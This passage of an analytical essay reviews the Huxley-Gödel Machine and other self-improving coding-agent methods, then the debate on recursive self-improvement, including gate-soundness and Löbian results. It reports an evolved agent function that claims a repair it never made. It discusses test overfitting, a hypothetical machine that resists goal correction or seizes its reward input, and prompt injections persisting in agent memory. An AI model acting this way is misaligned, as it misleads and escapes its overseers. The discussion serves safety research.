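A drawback of HGM is that the average agent takes only about 15 tests. HGM runs many tests in parallel, and easy tasks tend to finish first, so new agents often look better than they are. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed their first ten tests and then did worse, and that the bias had almost disappeared after 50. Most agents in an 800-test run take fewer than that. HGM reduces the risk of choosing an overrated agent by basing its final choice on a cautious estimate, which would rank 45 passes in 60 tests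 above three in three.

### HGM's results

Wang and colleagues checked whether each method's guide to the search predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. For DGM and SICA, the guide was the agent's own score. For HGM, they used the clade's record but removed the agent itself and the branch with the best descendant, so that the prediction didn't contain the answer. The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions based on more tests:

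| Correlation | HGM | DGM | SICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

HGM's estimate does best in every row, although its unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small. Each method was also evaluated on the tree it grew itself, so the methods were not compared on the same agents. The figures support the claim that an agent's own score is a poor predictor more firmly than the claim that HGM's estimate is a good one.

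The team then gave each method the same starting agent and 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini took the tests. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, two sizes of the open model Qwen3-Coder divided the work the same way.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
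| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA hit repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests. HGM solved 34 of the 60 tasks there and DGM solved 32. A score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points, and the team reports one score per method with no spread over repeated runs, so the two-task lead could easily be luck. HGM's saving in computing time is much larger, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which another search method could also do.

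In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) ran a simplified form of HGM's selection rule twelve times on each of four combinations of model and benchmark. On held-out tasks, it beat the starting scaffold by 3.7 to 6.6 points on average. The standard deviation between runs was 2.4 to 4.7 points, about as large as HGM's lead over DGM. Their models and one of their benchmarks differ from those in the KAUST experiments, but the results suggest that the search finds improvements and that single runs aren't enough to rank methods this close together.

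HGM had a stronger result on the full SWE-bench Verified, where its score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, or 41 more tasks out of 500, in a run of 8,000 tests. The search had used those same tasks, however, so some of the gain may be overfitting. Wang and colleagues therefore tried the agent on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks. The agent solved 40.1% of the 207 tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified, and its ancestor solved 34.8%. This gain of 11 tasks is smaller than the gain on SWE-bench Verified, but it is probably the best evidence that the edits were useful in general.

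The claim of "human-level" performance also comes from SWE-bench Lite, and it refers to human skill at designing coding agents, not at programming. With GPT-5, HGM's agent solved 57.3% of the 300 tasks. The best officially checked entry from human designers, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 56.7%. The difference is two tasks, or one among the 207 unseen tasks. When both scaffolds used the same model, GPT-5 mini, HGM's lead on the unseen tasks was also one task. HGM matched the best human-designed scaffold on this leaderboard as of September 2025, which is impressive for an automatic search, but the results don't show that it did better.

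All these gains come from changes to the scaffold, since the language models' weights never change. In the 60-task experiment, a stronger model, GPT-5, wrote the edits, so the search may partly have transferred GPT-5's knowledge of good working habits into instructions for GPT-5 mini. The edits vary in quality. Wang and colleagues highlight one that they interpret as the agent being "self-motivated" to modify itself repeatedly. The code they print includes a new function that diagnoses errors, writes messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module", and reports an attempted repair without making one.

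### What Theorem 1 proves

According to Theorem 1 of the HGM paper, access to the true CMP values is sufficient to implement the Gödel machine in this setting. The machine holds one parent agent and its newest child. It keeps one of them, has that agent modify itself, and repeats this until the budget runs out. It can never return to a discarded agent, so every agent it can still reach descends from the one it keeps. An agent's CMP therefore equals the expected final result of keeping it, and the best choice is the agent with the higher CMP.

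The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. Only the final agent earns any reward, tests are repeatable under the same conditions, and each self-modification uses one unit of a known budget. The machine also has a way to value every agent, and its proofs require no resources. This last assumption removes the main practical obstacle to the original Gödel machine, while repeatable tests avoid the single-trial problem of the success-story algorithm.

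HGM departs from this setting because it can return to any agent in its tree and its experiments count tests against the budget, whereas the theorem counts only edits. More importantly, the theorem applies to exact CMP values and does not bound the error of HGM's estimate. The title calls HGM "an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine", but evidence that the approximation is good has to come from the correlations.

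### Successors in 2026

The most direct comparison is in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Liu, Liu and colleagues, who have no KAUST affiliation. They kept HGM's search but changed the evidence available for each edit. An HGM agent examines one failed attempt before it edits itself, whereas an agent in the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) may compare its attempts at two tasks, or its own attempt with that of an agent from another branch.

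Both methods used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 tests and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and MGM raised it to 78.3%. The gap was larger on Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 50.8%, HGM 77.9% and MGM 93.2%. The team also tested the Polyglot scaffolds, unchanged, on tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. MGM scored 26.7%, but HGM scored 13.3%, below the starting agent's 16.7%, so HGM's edits don't always transfer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs, so the smaller differences are as uncertain as HGM's lead over DGM.

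In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) also share experience between branches by editing agents in groups. Their system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but part of the rise probably comes from switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. A version of DGM that switched models on the same schedule is a fairer comparison, and it reached 56.7%. HGM's identical score is a coincidence, because it used other models and a smaller set of tasks.

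| System | Language model | SWE-bench Verified tasks | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Subset of up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| HGM | GPT-5 for edits, GPT-5 mini for tests | 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| HGM, long run | GPT-5 mini for tests | 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | 20.0% | 71.0% |
| HGM, run by Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 73.3% |
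| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% |

These systems can't be ranked by their final scores, because the models and tasks differ. A newer language model can raise scores more than a whole run of scaffold edits. With Qwen3.6, for example, the starting agent already scored higher than the best agent HGM had found with GPT-5 mini on the 60-task set.

Other successors widen what the agent may change. In DGM and HGM, people wrote the rules for selecting agents, and the agents can't edit them. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends DGM by putting the procedure that generates new versions in the same editable program as the agent that performs the tasks. This comes closer to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) lets a fixed model rewrite both its scaffold and its strategy for rewriting, except for an outermost layer that it can't change. With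 DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four text-based game environments. In the hardest environment, based on NetHack, the model was too weak to make progress, and rewriting the scaffold didn't help. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), edits its scaffold while it works on a task instead of in a separate search.

Editing a scaffold may not be the best use of computing time. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared it with trying each task several times. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three language models. Without access to the tests that check the answers, the original scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks, an evolved scaffold solved 67.4%, and choosing among five attempts with the original scaffold solved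 72.3%. When they evolved a scaffold on some tasks and tested it on 34 others, the average gain was zero.

Their experiments used a different search method, Agentic Harness Engineering, so they don't directly refute HGM or DGM. However, HGM's published results don't include a comparison with repeated attempts. The same team found a clear benefit in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only refine its play and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. The games gave detailed feedback and left much more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench.

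## What the work implies for the debate on self-improving AI

HGM and its successors improve the code around a language model. Frontier laboratories go further and use language models to help build the next models, and in 2026 several of their leaders called for a slowdown. The research from KAUST and IDSIA does not consistently support either side of that debate.

### What is being improved?

In the July 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Zhe Ren, Schmidhuber and colleagues from Jilin University, KAUST and other institutions describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the language model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. Scaffold edits are quick and easy to undo. Changing the weights takes longer and can spread a skill across many kinds of task, but faults in the weights are hard to trace. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend testing changes in the scaffold and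 training them into the model only once they have proved stable. Even then, training tends to favour average behaviour and may lose rare but important ways of recovering from errors.

HGM changes only Σ. Schmidhuber argued in September 2026 that full RSI requires self-improving hardware in the physical world as well as self-improving software. He estimates that computing was about 100 million times more expensive in 1987, and says that the lower price has made software-based RSI practical. Much of the progress in self-improving software therefore came from the people who designed and built cheaper hardware, not from the software itself.

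The opposing view is that software can greatly speed up its own development on hardware that people supply. The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

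These figures suggest that AI development can speed up considerably long before machines build their own chips. They don't refute Schmidhuber, whose claim is partly about what "full" should mean.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that, by Anthropic's own figures, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Producing more code does not necessarily speed up research by the same factor. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time, even doing it instantly would only double the engineer's overall speed.

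In September, Anthropic published a broader measure. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and collaborates on more than 90%, but none of the work is fully autonomous, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) how Anthropic got the number. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. The share of work that Claude leads had been below 1% in February.

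Whether this is RSI depends on the definition. Claude helps build a successor that can do more of the work on the next model, whereas a Gödel machine would rewrite itself. The self-improving system is the whole laboratory, including its staff. In AP's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies that the change in degree matters, because AI works much faster than people and the process speeds up as AI does more of it. The METR estimate supports Aguirre's view that the process is speeding up, but doesn't show how far the acceleration will go.

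### Who checks the improvement?

A self-improving system needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. The main designs in this line of work use different tests:

| Test | Used by | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of higher expected utility | Gödel machine | True axioms about the machine and its world | Rejects good changes it cannot prove |
| Higher long-term rate of reward | Success-story algorithm | A reward that reflects what the designers want | Luck can save a bad change, and harm may come before the undo |
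| Score on test tasks | DGM and HGM | Repeatable tasks with answers a program can check | A higher score may not mean a better agent |

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) define a gate as a program that compares an agent with its proposed replacement and always returns yes or no. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. In their first theorem, they prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

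The proof builds a replacement that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate expects. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. The replacement q works like this:

q outputs 0 if the gate accepts q, and 1 if the gate rejects q

If the gate accepts q, q scores 0, so the gate has approved a change that is no improvement. If it rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

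A gate that uses coin tosses and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist either, because working through every possible sequence of tosses would turn it into a perfect gate. Moser and colleagues also rule out a perfect search through a list of proposals. They acknowledge that the result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem, which Schmidhuber had already discussed as a limit on the Gödel machine.

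A gate can still be sound if it is willing to miss improvements, which is the choice the Gödel machine makes.

Few coding agents contain an exact copy of the gate that judges them, and the theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary gates fail. But an agent that gets feedback from the same tests many times can learn to pass them without a copy. Developers can recover the guarantees by running a limited number of candidates for a limited time, but the guarantees then apply only to the score from those limited runs. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true score. For example, an agent tested for ten minutes at a time might gain a point in each round from shortcuts that cause crashes an hour later.

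*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines a different risk, that an agent changes itself until it can no longer generalise from its data. Its example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 points, even random ones. If the learner raises the degree whenever that improves the fit, it will eventually classify its 20 points perfectly without having learned anything about new ones.

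They prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantee of learning if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the rules it could ever reach. Capacity here means, roughly, how many points the rules can fit however those points are labelled. Their remedy is to accept an edit only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

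The proof assumes that the data come independently from a fixed source, which is rarely true for an agent in operation. The guarantee also has to hold for every possible source. Large neural networks often learn well despite enormous capacity, so losing the guarantee doesn't mean that learning will fail. The model's agents are short-sighted Gödel machines that adopt an edit when they can prove it immediately increases utility. Schmidhuber's version considers all future utility and could in principle predict the overfitting. The theorem is a better warning for systems such as HGM, which select on test scores and have no counterpart to the second gate.

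Proof-based systems have a further problem, the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose a machine reasons in a formal system T and is considering a smarter successor that will also act only on proofs in T. It can't check those proofs in advance, because nobody has found them yet. It would therefore like to prove, for every statement φ:

if T proves φ, then φ is true

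Suppose a formal system T, which includes standard arithmetic, can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ. By Löb's theorem, T can then already prove φ itself. If T could prove this for every φ, it could prove everything, including 1 = 2, so a consistent T can't prove its own reliability in general. A stronger system can prove that T is reliable, so a machine can trust successors that reason in weaker systems than its own. But each generation can then prove less than the one before.

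The obstacle doesn't affect every rewrite. A Gödel machine can still prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results faster, since that doesn't require it to trust a successor's reasoning in general. The obstacle arises with a new proof searcher, the kind of rewrite RSI most needs. Ren and colleagues call reasoning about more capable successors a core challenge but don't offer a solution. HGM avoids the obstacle by not using proofs.

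The survey gives practical advice on testing. The component that proposes changes should not also approve them, and a different evaluator should produce the final results. If the evaluator improves, it should only add tests, and people should audit the additions. Ren and colleagues also want developers to report whole learning curves, results from several runs, performance on unseen tasks and any loss of earlier abilities.

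Frontier laboratories meet these standards only in part. An automatic check screens every action by Anthropic's research agents and blocked about one in 47,000 in August, Reuters reported. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to IT之家. These checks screen for dangerous actions, not for changes that make the next model worse. Using Claude to grade Claude's share of the work also leaves room for shared errors.

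METR provided an outside check, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concludes that evidence on automated AI research across the field depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It adds that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

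### Do goals survive?

The Gödel machine's design provides a clear argument that self-improving systems would keep their goals. The machine uses its current utility function to judge any replacement. Suppose that keeping the current function scores 100 by that function, and that switching would lead to a future that scores 70. The new function might score the same future at 500, but the machine doesn't use that score in its decision, so it keeps the current function. It could still accept a new function that gave nearly the same answers with much less computing.

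The rule protects a bad goal equally well. Suppose a hospital wants patients to wait less but gives the machine a utility function based on recorded waiting times, and the machine discovers that registering patients late improves the record. A corrected goal would score worse under the existing one, so the machine has no reason to adopt it and some reason to stop anyone from imposing it. Each proven improvement makes the machine better at keeping false records, which is consistent with the Global Optimality Theorem.

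Since the utility is usually total reward, designers could try to keep control by rewarding different behaviour when they notice a mistake. The machine might then get more reward by taking over the reward input than by doing what people want. If its axioms describe that input accurately, it could even prove that taking over the input would increase its utility. The success-story algorithm is vulnerable to the same problem because it has no separate record of what the reward was meant to measure.

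Language-model agents have no utility function that anyone can inspect. Their aims come from the model's training, their instructions and the tests used to select which versions to keep. HGM doesn't change the model's weights, which probably limits how far an agent's aims can shift, but its agents can rewrite their own prompts and control code. A benchmark of software repairs wouldn't show whether an edited agent had stopped asking for permission. Ren and colleagues list goal drift among the risks of repeated self-modification and recommend counting safety violations after each round. They also say that any change to the weights invalidates earlier safety results, so developers have to test the model again.

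### Is it safe?

Schmidhuber has been more optimistic about advanced AI than many other prominent researchers. In a 2023 interview with the *Guardian*, he said that its development could not be stopped, and that people could use the same tools against those who misuse them. In talks and interviews since the 2010s, he has argued that very intelligent machines would be curious, and therefore fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, at least until they understood it. He expects them to be interested mostly in one another and to expand into space, where nearly all the resources are, which would leave them little reason to fight over the Earth.

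At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber presented compression progress as a good goal for AI. Yudkowsky objected that an agent with this goal could build a device that encrypts very simple data and later reveals the key. Each key would give apparent noise a short description, so the agent would collect a large reward without needing people, science or art.

Another difficulty is that Schmidhuber's own theory suggests a curious agent should lose interest in humans as it comes to understand them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's results on stagnation also suggest this, although they expect an exception for subjects such as biology, which might keep humans interesting for a very long time. But an agent could be interested in humans without being concerned for their welfare, just as biologists dissect mice they find interesting. Even if machines eventually leave for space, they would start out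 on Earth and might use a lot of its resources first.

The KAUST papers take a more cautious approach. HGM's ethics statement relies on sandboxing, or running the agents' code in an isolated environment. Sandboxing protects other systems during the search but doesn't show that the winning agent is safe to use outside the sandbox.

Ren and colleagues go further and recommend treating a self-improving agent as untrusted code. They consider the risk greatest where an agent can edit its whole scaffold, as in HGM. An ordinary prompt injection, in which hidden text misleads an agent, may affect only one task. A self-improving agent might save the false instruction in its memory or build it into a tool, and pass it on to later versions. Before the system accepts a change, they want separate checks that it works, stays within the agent's permissions and copes with random disturbances. This is good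 advice, although these checks, like other gates, can guarantee only the properties they test. Schmidhuber co-authored the survey, so his public optimism about the long term evidently doesn't rule out strict controls on present systems.

Calls to slow down came from companies that were automating their research quickly. In June, Anthropic proposed a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow or pause frontier development and verify that the others were doing the same. According to The Next Web, it argued that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and several other AI leaders joined him. Aguirre told AP that pursuing fully autonomous RSI was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

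The evidence of immediate danger is weaker than that language suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is a reasonable case for preparing a slowdown before anyone can show it is necessary, especially if an intelligence explosion would be hard to see coming.

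HGM shows how hard it would be to define what a slowdown covers. Its experiments were cheap and trained no model, so limits on large training runs would not apply to similar work. Those limits would probably still slow scaffold-based systems by delaying the stronger models they depend on.
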